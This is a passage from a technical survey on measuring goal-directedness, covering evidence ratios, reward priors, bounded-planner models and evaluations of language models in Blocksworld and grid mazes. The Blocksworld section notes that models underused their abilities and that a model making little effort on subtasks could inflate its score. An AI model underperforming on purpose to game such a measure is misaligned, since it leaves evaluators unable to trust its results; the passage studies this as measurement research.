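Moving a single mistake to a different place changes the Boltzmann score by a factor of eight but doesn't change the score under a constant error rate. A long record of behavior can show whether mistakes are concentrated where they lose the agent little reward, which favors the Boltzmann rule, or are equally common everywhere, which favors a constant rate. In their 2024 paper on ValueWalk, Bajgar and colleagues mention a related alternative in which the agent behaves rationally except for occasional deviations.

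### Fixing, fitting and averaging

An observer can fix β in advance, fit it to the record, average over a prior on it, or infer it together with the reward. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) reports that current reward learning methods either fix β or estimate it jointly with the reward. Ramachandran and Amir fixed β for simplicity, but noted that the probability of the actions should depend on it. Bajgar and colleagues still fix it in QVIRL and leave inferring it to future work.

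Averaging over p means integrating each term of the formulas above from 0.5 to 1 and dividing by the width of the interval, 0.5. For the flawless walker, the first term integrates to (1 − 0.5⁹)/9 = 0.111, and all five add up to 0.260. Dividing by 0.5 and multiplying by 256/9 gives a ratio of 14.8. For the walker with one mistake, the terms add up to 0.040, which gives a ratio of 2.3.

| Treatment | Always heads for cell 5 | Same, with one mistake |
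|---|---|---|
| Fix p at 0.9 | 27.5 | 3.1 |
| Fit p to the record | 57 | 3.3 |
| Average over p, uniform from 0.5 to 1 | 14.8 | 2.3 |
| Average over β, uniform from 0 to 10 | 43 | 1.0 |

Fitting β gives the highest scores, but they are biased upward, like MEG's estimates from a few episodes. With cell 5 as the only candidate, a coin-tosser's fitted ratio averages 2.6 instead of 1 over all 256 patterns, and 4.2 if β can also be negative. A fitted score therefore needs a correction for this bias, or a second record on which to test the fitted β.

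Averaging keeps the coin-tosser's mean at exactly 1, but the result depends on the prior. The uniform prior on p gives about twice the 7.5 that came from averaging over every error rate from 0 to 1, because it gives no probability to agents that avoid their goals. A uniform prior on β from 0 to 10 puts most of its probability on agents that almost never slip, though it may look equally neutral. It reduces the second walker's ratio to 1.0, and extending the range to 20 reduces it to 0.50. An observer who chooses a wide range out of caution is therefore assuming that a goal-seeker hardly ever makes mistakes.

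Joint inference and averaging give the same evidence ratio if they use the same priors, since both add up the same likelihoods. Joint inference also shows which levels of rationality the record supports. With the uniform prior on p, the posterior mean of p is 0.88 for the flawless walker, 0.77 for the one with a single mistake and 0.65 for the erratic one. The erratic walker's mean is above one half only because the prior excludes anything lower, so the posterior for p needs to be read together with the evidence ratio.

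Joint inference can also allow β to vary. *Robots That Know What to Ask* gives each feature its own rationality parameter, because a person demonstrating a task may attend to one feature and neglect another. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) analyses a method that gives each demonstrator a separate β, fixed before the reward is fitted. In a measure of goal-directedness, each additional unknown β adds the usual penalty for a more flexible model.

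Knowing independently how often the system makes mistakes would be a reason to fix β. Ghosal and colleagues estimated this by asking seven volunteers to pursue rewards specified in advance. They fitted β on four rewards and tested it on a fifth. The fitted value did better than the default when volunteers gave demonstrations, which slippery controls made difficult. It did no worse when they chose between two paths, which they did almost perfectly. The same people needed different values for different tasks, so a calibrated β is only trustworthy for tasks of similar difficulty. Calibration also assumes that the system is pursuing the reward it was given, which is reasonable for a volunteer who has agreed to do so but circular for a system that may have no goals.

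An observer can check whether β is stable by fitting it under several known goals. For the short-sighted people in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, the fitted value hardly varied between rewards, but for over-optimistic people it varied a lot, so a single fixed β is a poor choice for them. Even when β is stable and the model fits closely, the observer may still be unable to identify the goal. The model fitted extremely short-sighted people well, but almost equally well under every reward.

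If p has not been calibrated, averaging over it is the safest choice for a short record, provided that the observer also reports how the ratio changes with p. The flawless walker's ratio is above 1 for every p above one half, so goal-seeking explains its record better than the coin does, however the observer handles p. The ratio for the walker with one mistake is above 1 only if the observer assumes that a goal-seeker errs more than about one time in fifty.

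## How the choice of reward prior changes the score

An observer who sets β at ln 9 and gives each of the nine single-cell rewards a prior probability of 1/9 calculates an evidence ratio of 27.5 for the walker that always heads for cell 5. Changing only the reward prior could move the ratio for the same eight steps anywhere from almost zero to 110. The 2016 survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* lists the preference among rewards as one of the main differences between methods of inverse reinforcement learning. A measure of goal-directedness also needs such a preference, because without it every policy can get the same score.

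### Priors and the rewards they favour

For an observer who knows nothing about the rewards, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior, in which each state's reward is equally likely to lie anywhere between −Rmax and Rmax. For an observer who doesn't want to choose Rmax, they suggest an unbounded prior that gives every reward function the same density. The unbounded prior can't work on the line, because adding the same number to every cell's reward leaves the agent's choices unchanged. The likelihood therefore has an infinite integral whatever the agent does, and neither the evidence nor the posterior exists. The bounded prior does work, but it can lead to more wrong actions than an informed prior. In Choi and Kim's five-state chain, the posterior mean gave the wrong action in one state under a prior centred on the true rewards, and in two states under a uniform prior.

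Gaussian and Laplace priors suit problems in which most states have negligible rewards. The log probability of a reward function falls with the sum of the squared rewards under a Gaussian prior, and with the sum of their absolute sizes under a Laplace prior. A reward of 1 in one cell and a reward of 1/3 in all nine cells have the same sum of squares, so they are equally probable under a Gaussian prior. Their absolute sizes add up to 1 and 3, so the single-cell reward is more probable under a Laplace prior. The Laplace density printed in Ramachandran and Amir's paper integrates to 2 instead of 1. This doesn't affect the posterior, but it would make the evidence on nine cells 2⁹, or 512, times too large.

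For planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones, Ramachandran and Amir propose a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the reward range. Their density is symmetric, so it makes high rewards as likely as low ones. A Beta distribution with unequal parameters would match their description better.

All these priors treat states as independent. An Ising prior, which comes from the physics of magnets, links the rewards of neighbouring states. Ramachandran and Amir tested one on adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon for treasure and avoids guards and traps. A state records the agent's position and facts such as whether it has the key and whether the door is locked. States that differ in only one such fact often have similar rewards, since a locked door no longer matters once the agent has the treasure. They filled the dungeons with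 objects from a database of common-sense knowledge and compared the Ising prior with uniform and Gaussian priors on games of 10 to 1,000 states. The Ising prior gave significantly smaller errors in the inferred rewards, though the paper only plots these errors and doesn't give their values. The result supports the Ising prior as a description of rewards in dungeon games, but a different prior might work better in other settings.

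In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun describe each state by features and give similar rewards to states with similar features. Their method also learns which features matter, so a simple reward is one that varies smoothly with a few of them. They tested it on a 32 by 32 grid with coloured objects, where the reward was positive near both of two particular colours, negative near only the first, and zero elsewhere. With 16 or more example paths, the inferred rewards led to behaviour as good as the true reward did, and adding irrelevant colours did little harm. A Laplace prior on the feature weights improved a maximum entropy method, but that method could only add up features, so it could not represent the true reward.

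These definitions of simplicity disagree even on the line. In the table, a lower number means a simpler reward.

| Reward | Sum of squares (Gaussian) | Sum of sizes (Laplace) | Cells with a reward (sparsity) | Neighbouring pairs that differ (Ising, with two reward levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in cell 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 in each of cells 5 to 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 1/3 in every cell | 1 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
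| The erratic walker's four-cell reward | 7.9 | 5.3 | 4 | 5 |

An observer can also restrict the prior to a finite list of goals. Michini and How's *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains a complicated demonstration as a series of subgoals, each a positive reward in one state and zero elsewhere. Its prior favours a small number of subgoals and allows only states in which the observer has seen the agent act. This restriction saves a lot of computation and is reasonable if the demonstrator eventually reaches every subgoal. It is a problem in a score, however, because the observer draws up the list after seeing the behaviour. In the eight-cell test, the rule would exclude only cell 5, because the observer sees no step from it. That cell is the first walker's actual goal, so the walker's ratio would fall from 27.5 to 17.2.

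### Sparse at the peak, dense in the samples

A Laplace prior often produces a best estimate in which most rewards are exactly zero. Moving a reward away from zero lowers the log prior at a constant rate. If the move raises the log likelihood of the behaviour more slowly than that, the most probable value is exactly zero. Under a Gaussian prior, a small move away from zero barely lowers the log prior, so the best estimate is usually small but not zero. Ng and Russell's original algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning relies on the same effect as the Laplace prior. Ramachandran and Amir show that the algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior when the observer knows the expert's whole policy and that policy is optimal.

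The evidence, however, averages over the whole prior, and a continuous density gives no probability to any exact value, including zero. A Laplace prior's density peaks at sparse rewards, but the prior almost never produces a sparse reward function. A given cell's reward lies within a tenth of the prior's scale of zero with probability 0.095. In about one in 45 million draws, one reward exceeds the scale in absolute value and the other eight stay below a tenth of it.

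Hirsh, Barajas-Solano and Kutz (2021) show the same thing in ordinary regression in *Sparsifying Priors for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Model Discovery*. They generated 400 noisy data points from a model with ten coefficients, seven of which were zero. The Laplace posterior centred on the true values, but it was so wide that its samples were not sparse and relevant coefficients were hard to tell from irrelevant ones. Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart (2014) prove a stronger result in *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors*, for a model with one observation per coefficient. When all n coefficients are zero and the Laplace prior has the strength usually chosen to make the best estimate accurate, the posterior puts almost no probability within a distance of order √(n/log n) of the truth. They call the full posterior "a useless object". A prior strong enough to push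 the irrelevant coefficients to zero would also flatten the relevant ones.

A spike-and-slab prior separates the two tasks by making each reward exactly zero with some probability (the spike) and otherwise drawing it from a broad distribution (the slab). In the regression by Hirsh and colleagues, this prior gave the seven irrelevant coefficients posteriors with sharp spikes at zero. On the line, if each cell has a reward with probability 1/9, then 39 per cent of draws have exactly one rewarded cell and 35 per cent have none. With no reward anywhere, the agent chooses by coin toss, so the no-reward draws keep the evidence ratio against the coin from falling below 0.35. Removing these draws from the prior makes the ratio a comparison of goals with chance.

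The difference grows with the number of states. *Risk and Regret of Hierarchical Bayesian Learners* (2015) finds that under a Laplace prior, the penalty for averaging seems to grow in proportion to the number of components, because the prior never sets any of them to zero. Under a spike-and-slab prior, the bound on the penalty depends mainly on how many components are nonzero. Suppose a goal in one of 1,000 states predicts an agent's behaviour only if the other 999 rewards stay within a tenth of the prior's scale. Under a Laplace prior, the penalty is about 3,400 bits. Under a spike-and-slab prior that expects one rewarded state, it is about 11 bits, mostly for identifying the state. The penalty also depends on the spike's probability. The paper recommends a value close to 1 in large problems and notes that researchers commonly use 1/2. At 1/2, every set of rewarded states is equally probable,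 so each has a penalty of 1,000 bits in this example.

Castillo and colleagues recommend first drawing the number of nonzero components, with probabilities that fall slightly faster than exponentially, and then choosing which components they are. In one version for the line, the probability of s rewarded cells is proportional to 9⁻ˢ. Any particular set of four cells is then about 10,000 times less probable a priori than any particular single cell. Even if the erratic walker's four-cell reward fit its eight steps perfectly, it would make those steps only about 340 times more probable than cell 1 does, so cell 1 remains the more probable explanation. If the walker repeated its steps twice more, that factor could reach 340³, or 39 million, and outweigh the prior.

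A prior based on description length extends the same idea beyond counting cells. It gives more weight to a reward with a short program, even if the reward is dense, such as one that increases by one unit per cell.

### When every reward is equally plausible

Now suppose the observer has no preference among reward functions. Each reward function labels one of the two actions in each cell as right, and gives a reward of 1 for taking it and 0 for taking the other. This is the reward from the greedy planner-reward pair, and following the label is always worth one unit more than ignoring it. With eight observed cells there are 2⁸ = 256 relevant labellings, and the observer gives each the same prior probability.

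Let p be the probability that the agent follows a label, which depends on β. If a labelling agrees with m of the eight observed steps, those steps have probability pᵐ(1 − p)⁸⁻ᵐ. For any pattern of steps, the number of labellings that agree with it in exactly m cells is (8 choose m). The evidence is therefore

(1/256) Σ_m (8 choose m) pᵐ (1 − p)⁸⁻ᵐ = (1/256) (p + 1 − p)⁸ = 1/256.

A coin-tosser produces the pattern with the same probability, so the evidence ratio is exactly 1 for all 256 patterns and every β. The walker that heads for cell 5, the one that always steps right and the erratic one therefore all have the same ratio.

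Maximising also fails to distinguish the walkers. Every pattern has one labelling that agrees with all eight steps, and that labelling makes those steps (2p)⁸ times as likely as the coin does. When p is 0.9, this ratio is 110 for every walker, so maximising rates them all as excellent, whereas averaging rates them all as no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard say that behavioural definitions of goal-directedness are too permissive unless researchers qualify them, and here only the qualification can distinguish one walker from another.

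The averaged ratio rises above 1 if the walkers repeat their moves. After three passes through the eight cells, any walker that always makes the same move from a given cell has a ratio of about 5,300, because a labelling learned from the first pass predicts the next two. But this ratio detects only consistency, because a labelling that the agent follows nine times in ten makes the same predictions as a device with a separate habit in each cell. Allowing every reward therefore turns the agent model into a device model.

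### Changes that preserve the ranking and changes that reverse it

An observer can mix the two priors by giving the nine locations a total weight of w and the 256 labellings the rest. For one step from each cell, the mixed ratio is

w × (ratio from the nine locations) + (1 − w) × 1.

For the walker that heads for cell 5, the formula gives 14.3 when w is 0.5 and 1.27 when w is 0.01. Its value rises steadily with the location ratio, so mixing moves every score towards 1 but never past it, and the walkers stay in the same order. When the walks are repeated, mixing still preserves the order of consistent walkers, but it can move a score past 1. After three passes, the erratic walker's ratio is 0.05 from the locations alone and about 2,600 with w at 0.5.

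Moving prior weight between locations can also change which walker has the higher ratio. If cell 5 gets half the prior and the other eight cells share the rest, the first walker's ratio rises from 27.5 to about 64, while the ratio of the walker that always steps right falls from 7.7 to 4.3. If cell 9 gets the extra weight instead, the walker that always steps right has the higher ratio.

| Prior | Heads for cell 5 | Always steps right | Erratic |
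|---|---|---|---|
| Nine locations, equal weights | 27.5 | 7.7 | 0.10 |
| Half locations, half labellings | 14.3 | 4.3 | 0.55 |
| 1 per cent locations, 99 per cent labellings | 1.27 | 1.07 | 0.99 |
| Half on cell 5 | 64 | 4.3 | 0.06 |
| Half on cell 9 | 15.5 | 31 | 0.06 |
| A quarter on the erratic walker's own list | 20.7 | 5.7 | 27.6 |

In the last row, the observer describes rewards in a language that has a two-bit name for "follow the erratic walker's list". That reward gets a prior weight of 1/4, and the nine locations share the remaining 3/4. This is enough to rank the erratic walker first. The same method can rank any of the 256 patterns first.

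The ranking can reverse even without a rigged language. An observer might list the same state as four separate goals: being in the last cell, touching the right-hand wall, standing furthest from the left end and occupying cell 9. If all twelve goals on the list have equal weight, the walker that always steps right scores 21.0 and the one that heads for cell 5 scores 20.7. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), whose method needs a list of the goals people might have, warns of this distortion when some goals have many more variations than others. It suggests treating each possible state as one goal, which removes the duplicates, but the observer must still decide what counts as a state.

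If a change of prior raises no reward's weight by more than a factor of a and lowers none by more than a factor of b, each walker's evidence changes within the same limits. Two walkers can therefore swap places only if their scores differ by a factor of less than a × b. Giving cell 9 half the weight raises its weight by a factor of 4.5 and lowers the others by a factor of 1.78, so it can only swap walkers whose scores differ by a factor of less than 8. The scores 27.5 and 7.7 differ by a factor of 3.6. After four passes the factor is about 12, and this change of prior no longer reverses the order. The limit does not apply when one observer rules out a reward that another allows, as in the last row of the table.

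Measures that don't accumulate data have no such protection. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define an agent's intelligence as the reward it collects across all computable environments, weighted by their simplicity. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that changing the description language can bring any computable policy arbitrarily close to the maximum score. It can also push AIXI, the ideal agent that maximises the score under the original language, close to the minimum. Their construction puts a large weight on an environment that gives no further reward once the agent departs from a chosen policy. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the language can change the ranking of agents, but report that natural choices of language made little difference for simple agents.

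### Comparing a goal with the simplest policy that serves it

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, proposed a measure that does not weigh goals by a prior and average over them. It asks whether pursuing a goal takes more complexity than stating it. In a known environment, the measure comes down to

g(π) = max over U of [ min K(π′) − K(U) ],

where K is the length of the shortest program, U is a utility function, and the minimum runs over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π for U. Kosoy's full version also chooses the agent's beliefs about its environment and subtracts a penalty for contrived ones.

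A reward for following a policy's own list of moves does not raise g, because K(U) is then about as large as K(π) and the policy itself is among those that do well enough. A constant reward does not raise g either, because the simplest policy does as well as any other. Changing the description language changes g by at most a constant, and Kosoy contrasts this with Legg and Hutter's measure.

In a known, finite environment, a planner of fixed length can turn any U into an optimal policy, so g cannot exceed the planner's length. The same limit applies to the agent-device odds. Kosoy avoids it in two ways. If the agent starts with a universal prior over environments, no program can find the optimal policy, so g has no upper limit. Alternatively, the complexity measure can include the logarithm of running time, as speed priors do. A go program would then score highly if the rules of go are short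 and every policy that plays as well needs either a large network or a very long search.

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel define a later version of the score as minus the logarithm of the probability that a policy drawn from some baseline does at least as well as the agent. Suppose the baseline makes all 512 policies on the line equally likely, the goal is cell 5, and the agent is equally likely to start in any cell. Two policies are optimal, differing only in cell 5, so each scores log₂(512/2) = 8 bits. A policy that goes wrong only in cell 2 never reaches the goal from cells 1 and 2. Sixteen policies do at least as well, so it scores 5 bits. A policy with the same mistake scored zero under the ratio based on sparse random rewards, so this version gives imperfect agents much more reasonable scores.

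The baseline now takes the place of the goal-free model. The policy that always steps right is the only optimal one for cell 9, so it scores 9 bits against the uniform baseline, more than the walker that heads for cell 5. Kosoy and Appel suggest a simplicity prior as the baseline. If that prior gives "always step right" a probability of one quarter because its description is short, the policy scores at most 2 bits. This version takes the goal as given. An observer who had to find the goal should subtract the 3.2 bits needed to pick one cell out of nine, which would leave no positive score.

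### Systems with complicated goals

All these penalties lower the score of a system whose goal is complicated. Suppose two agents make binary choices, and each makes the right choice for its goal nine times in ten. The first agent's goal takes 3.2 bits to state, and the second's takes 200. Each choice supplies an average of about 0.53 bits of evidence against the hypothesis that the agent is choosing by coin flip. This evidence offsets the complexity penalty after about six choices for the first agent and about 380 for the second, although both pursue their goals equally reliably. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticizes Legg and Hutter's measure on similar grounds, because an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity below 100 bits, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

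After a short record, the low score correctly reflects how little evidence there is, but it understates how devoted the agent is to its goal. This error shrinks as the record grows, since 200 bits spread over 10,000 choices is only 0.02 bits per choice.

However, more data of the same kind does not make a goal a better explanation than a device. On the line, a list of eight moves takes only eight bits, so a goal that takes 200 bits can never be the shorter explanation. In a world with 1,000 two-way choices, an arbitrary list takes 1,000 bits, while the same goal still takes 200. An observer who suspects a complicated goal therefore needs to watch the system in a large environment, or in several, where stating the goal once can replace listing many separate habits. A complicated goal can also score well in Kosoy's measure if every policy that achieves it is even more complicated.

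### Learning the prior from other systems

An observer who has watched similar systems can choose the prior that best predicted their behavior. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) comes close to this by inferring a shared distribution over rewards and policies from several tasks. Its rewards are non-negative and sum to one across states, so larger rewards can't offset a smaller β.

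Suppose seven earlier walkers on the line all headed for cell 5. An observer who started with equal weights and updated them after each walker would now give cell 5 a probability of (7 + 1)/(7 + 9), or one half, and each other cell 1/16. This is the prior that gives the next walker a ratio of 64. One reason to use it is that the updated weights predicted the seven goals about 740 times as well as fixed equal weights did. Because the observer settles on the prior before the eighth walker moves, a coin-tosser's average ratio is still exactly 1. A complicated goal can gain probability in the same way. Once many systems of a certain kind have turned out to share it, the observer no longer has to penalize it by its full description length for each new system.

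The calculation assumes that the earlier walkers had goals and that the new one belongs with them. An observer who learns a prior only over goals unfairly favours the agent hypothesis, because habits can recur across systems too. After the same seven walks, a device model could give half its weight to the pattern of moves all seven shared, and it would then predict the eighth walker about as well as the goal does. To tell a goal from a habit, the observer would have to change the corridor, for instance by moving whatever attracts the walkers to cell 5.

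## Limited ability, mistaken beliefs and tests on language models

A system can pursue a goal steadily and still make the same mistake every time, because it plans badly or has false beliefs about its environment. The Boltzmann rule assigns low probability to repeated, serious mistakes, so the evidence ratio falls even though the system pursues its goal throughout.

Suppose a walker on the line of nine cells wants to reach cell 5 but can see only two cells in each direction, and steps left whenever cell 5 is out of sight. The observer again sees one step from every cell except cell 5. The walker steps right from cells 3 and 4 and left from the other six, so six of its eight steps are towards cell 5. If the observer assumes that a goal-seeker steps towards its goal nine times in ten, and gives all nine goals equal weight, the evidence ratio against the coin is 0.43, which means a coin toss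 explains the walker's steps better than a goal does.

A false belief can also leave the score high while the posterior favours the wrong goal. For example, a walker may want food that is in cell 5 but believe it is in cell 7. It heads for cell 7, and if it then steps left, its ratio is 16.7. Cells 6 and 7 together get 82 per cent of the posterior, and cell 5 gets 8 per cent.

The observer can also model a walker with limited sight. Suppose three planners are equally likely. One sees the whole line. The other two see only two cells, and when the goal is out of sight, one steps left and the other steps right. Each walker takes the step its planner recommends nine times in ten.

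| Walker | Full sight only | Three planners |
|---|---|---|
| Always heads for cell 5 | 27.5 | 10.4 |
| Heads for cell 5 but sees only two cells | 0.43 | 4.8 |
| Erratic | 0.10 | 0.46 |

The richer model detects the short-sighted walker, but it also weakens the evidence against the erratic one. A short-sighted walker that wants cell 6 and otherwise steps left would have made nearly all of the erratic walker's moves.

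Each further kind of error the observer allows makes a goal harder to refute. If the observer gives equal weight to every possible set of cells in which the walker mistakes the direction, each step has probability one half whatever the goal. The ratio is then exactly 1 for all 256 patterns, as it was when the observer allowed every possible reward. A planner model is therefore useful only if it rules out most patterns of mistakes, and the observer needs a reason for choosing it other than the record the model is meant to explain.

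### Planners that stop early

Limited planning time is one such reason, for people and machines alike. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that searches for a plan, gives up after examining a random number of states, carries out the partial plan it has found and then searches again. The search is random, and the agent follows whatever plan results. The paper's algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), keeps a set of weighted guesses, each pairing a goal with a plan. It extends a plan only when the agent has acted past the plan's end, so it doesn't have to solve the whole environment for every goal in advance.

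SIPS was tested in mazes where an agent wants one of three gems and each key opens only one door. In one maze, the agent picks up a key, sets off, then turns back for a second key that it also needs to reach the blue gem. After the agent turned back, the Boltzmann model still gave the yellow gem a high probability because it treats undoing earlier moves as ordinary noise. SIPS switched to the blue gem, as people did. Over ten paths, six of them inefficient or failed, the average judgements of eight people correlated at 0.89 with SIPS and at 0.51 with the Boltzmann model.

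The advantage in accuracy is less clear. Three quarters of the way through the paths, SIPS ranked the true gem first in 74 per cent of cases. The ordinary Boltzmann baseline did so in 33 per cent, which is no better than chance, but only because its planning algorithm had not converged. A version of the baseline that was given the states the agent would visit reached 80 per cent, though it typically gave the true gem a lower probability than SIPS did (0.42 compared with 0.61). Because the inefficient paths in this test came from the same kind of planner that SIPS assumes, the results for paths made by five volunteers are more informative. On those paths, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 79 per cent of the gem mazes and 73 per cent of a set of word-building puzzles.

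Zhi-Xuan and colleagues always compare a fixed list of 3 to 20 goals, so they report a posterior rather than the evidence. The unnormalised weights of the algorithm's guesses would also provide an estimate of the evidence, which an observer could compare with a goal-free model's prediction.

*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) comes closer to this by measuring how much a better planner model improves the prediction itself. It models people who choose among familiar routines as well as single actions. For instance, a taxi driver who knows the way to work may drive there first and then continue to a nearby destination, even if this is not the shortest route. In simulations of such drivers, the ordinary Boltzmann model assigned less probability to the true reward with each additional journey.

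They then applied both models to thousands of games in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. The ordinary model's fit hardly changed with the noise parameter β, so adjusting it could not make up for the wrong planner. Adding about 150 routines of the form "go to a well-known page" halved the negative log probability of the games. Halving it would, for example, raise a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰. Accuracy at guessing the target page rose only from 62 to 66 per cent.

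But this improvement need not be evidence of goals. The routines lead to pages such as "United States" and "Europe", so a goal-free model that tends to click towards famous topics might have gained much of it too. Routines are also extremely flexible. In a world with 500 states and 6 actions, 6⁵⁰⁰ different fixed rules could serve as a single routine. When Cundy and Filan inferred the taxi driver's routines along with the reward, they allowed at most three, each leading to one of 16 chosen cells. With this limit, the true reward had a posterior probability of 0.55, compared with less than 0.03 under the ordinary model.

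### Performance relative to ability

Another approach is to measure a system's abilities separately and ask how fully it uses them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual return − random return) / (best return for these abilities − random return),

where each return is an average. A score of 0 means that the system does no better than random choice, and 1 means that it does as well as its abilities allow. A weak system can therefore score 1 on a task it performs badly.

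The tests use Blocksworld, a simulated table with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In the information-gathering task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error of about 10 per cent. With four blocks, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the tallest two make one of 17. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 16.9 centimetres, but its towers average only 16.5. Its score is its actual gain over random choice, 1.5 centimetres, divided by the gain it was capable of, 1.9 centimetres, which gives 0.79.

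To estimate how well a model could perform given its abilities, Everitt and colleagues first test it on each part of the task separately. For the tower task, they ask it to estimate the height of a single block and record its errors. They then simulate 10,000 towers built by an agent that makes errors of the same size but always picks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. In a second task, the model must plan two towers of nearly equal height from blocks whose heights it knows. In a third, it must also build them, with a 20 per cent chance that an action goes wrong and a 20 per cent chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The last task combines all of these demands.

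The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. The scores are plotted but not listed. Most models scored below 1, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All the models measured each block fewer times when the measurement was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking any more. On the task that required planning and building, no model performed perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high because they built about as well as they did in isolation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, though they remained well below what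 its abilities allowed.

The ranking of the models was similar across the four tasks, which is some evidence that the score measures a stable property, though all the tasks use the same blocks. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current systems. Everitt and colleagues also left out runs in which a model failed to finish, which could have raised the weaker models' scores.

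Unlike an evidence ratio, this score takes the goal as given by the prompt. The method therefore cannot discover an unstated goal, and a low score may mean that the model has a competing aim, such as keeping its answers short. Further runs make the score more precise but don't push it upwards. The only goal-free alternative considered is random choice, so the agent wired to step right everywhere would score 1 for reaching cell 9.

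The definition of ability matters as much as the planner does in a Bayesian model. If the short-sighted walker's habit of stepping left counts as one of its limits, the walker scores 1. If only its eyesight counts, it scores less, because it could stop walking into the wall in cell 1 without seeing any further. Measuring ability on separate subtasks has a similar weakness. A model that makes little effort on the subtasks appears less able than it is, and it could score 1 if it makes equally little effort on the full task.

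### A language model in a maze

Looking inside a system may show whether its mistakes come from false beliefs about its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues try this with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They look for the model's internal representations of its goal and surroundings rather than infer a reward, because inverse reinforcement learning can go wrong in both its model of behaviour and its choice among rewards.

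The model receives a square grid as text, with symbols for itself, the goal and the walls, and chooses one move at a time. The grids range from 7 to 15 cells across and from open floor (density 0) to mazes without loops (density 1). For each of the 30 combinations of size and density, the researchers generated 10 grids and ran the model 10 times on each. They then trained small classifiers, known as probes, to read the contents of each cell from the model's internal activations before it begins to reason. They can calculate the best moves on this decoded map and compare them with the model's actual moves.

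| Grids | Moves that are optimal in the real grid | Wrong moves that are optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| 7 cells across | 97.3% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 60.1% |
| Density 0 | 100% | no wrong moves |
| Density 0.2 | 94.5% | 88.4% |
| Density 0.4 | 88.9% | 82.4% |
| Density 0.6 | 87.3% | 49.6% |
| Density 0.8 | 84.4% | 47.8% |
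| Density 1 | 66.6% | 37.4% |

A score based only on behaviour would have indicated a goal here, but a much weaker one in the mazes. At density 1 each cell has a single best move, which a random choice would match a quarter of the time. With an error rate fitted to the 66.6 per cent accuracy, each move adds an average of 0.38 to the log of the evidence ratio, compared with 1.39 for a perfect player. Over 20 typical moves, the odds are about 2,100 to 1 in favour of the goal over random choice. An observer who assumed that a goal-seeker errs only once in a hundred moves would get odds of about 37,000 to 1 against the goal from the same moves. But the prompt asks for the same thing in every grid, and the model may have been trying equally hard in all of them.

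The decoded maps support this explanation for some of the mistakes. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 57.9 per cent of the wrong moves would have been right if the map had been accurate. The explanation works best in the fairly open grids and worst in the mazes, where most mistakes remain unexplained.

Even the 57.9 per cent may be too high. A wrong move can fit the decoded map by chance, particularly in open areas where two directions are often equally good, and Arghal and colleagues don't estimate how often this happens. The real grid also accounts for more of the model's moves than the decoded map does, 86.9 per cent compared with 82.5 per cent on average over the grid sizes. Of the moves that were wrong according to the decoded map, 61 per cent were right in the real grid on the largest grids and 87 per cent on the smallest. The model must therefore often have had better information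 than the probe recovered.

Because the maps are blurred, the researchers consider up to ten possible positions for the agent and the goal. The maps then account for more moves than the real grid does. Part of this improvement is automatic, because more moves count as optimal when more positions are considered, just as when the observer on the line added planners.

It is also unclear whether the model uses the information that the probes detect. To test this, the researchers replaced some of its activations with those from a grid where the agent or goal was somewhere else. The chosen move never changed in 456 attempts when they replaced activations in a single layer, but it always changed when they did so in all layers. The relevant information therefore appears to be spread across the network.

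The behavioural tests provide better evidence that the model was not just following a simple habit. Reflecting, rotating or transposing the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to performance over 300 pairs of grids. A model that just tended to go right, for example, would have done worse after these changes. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time.

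The model also sometimes picked up useless keys. With the door removed, it did so in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Where two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. These detours are predictable, but an observer who scored only the stated goal would treat them as noise. The observer could predict them better by assuming that the model had either a second, weaker goal or a habit of approaching keys, though the detours alone are not enough to tell which assumption is right.

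### A posterior over a language model's rewards

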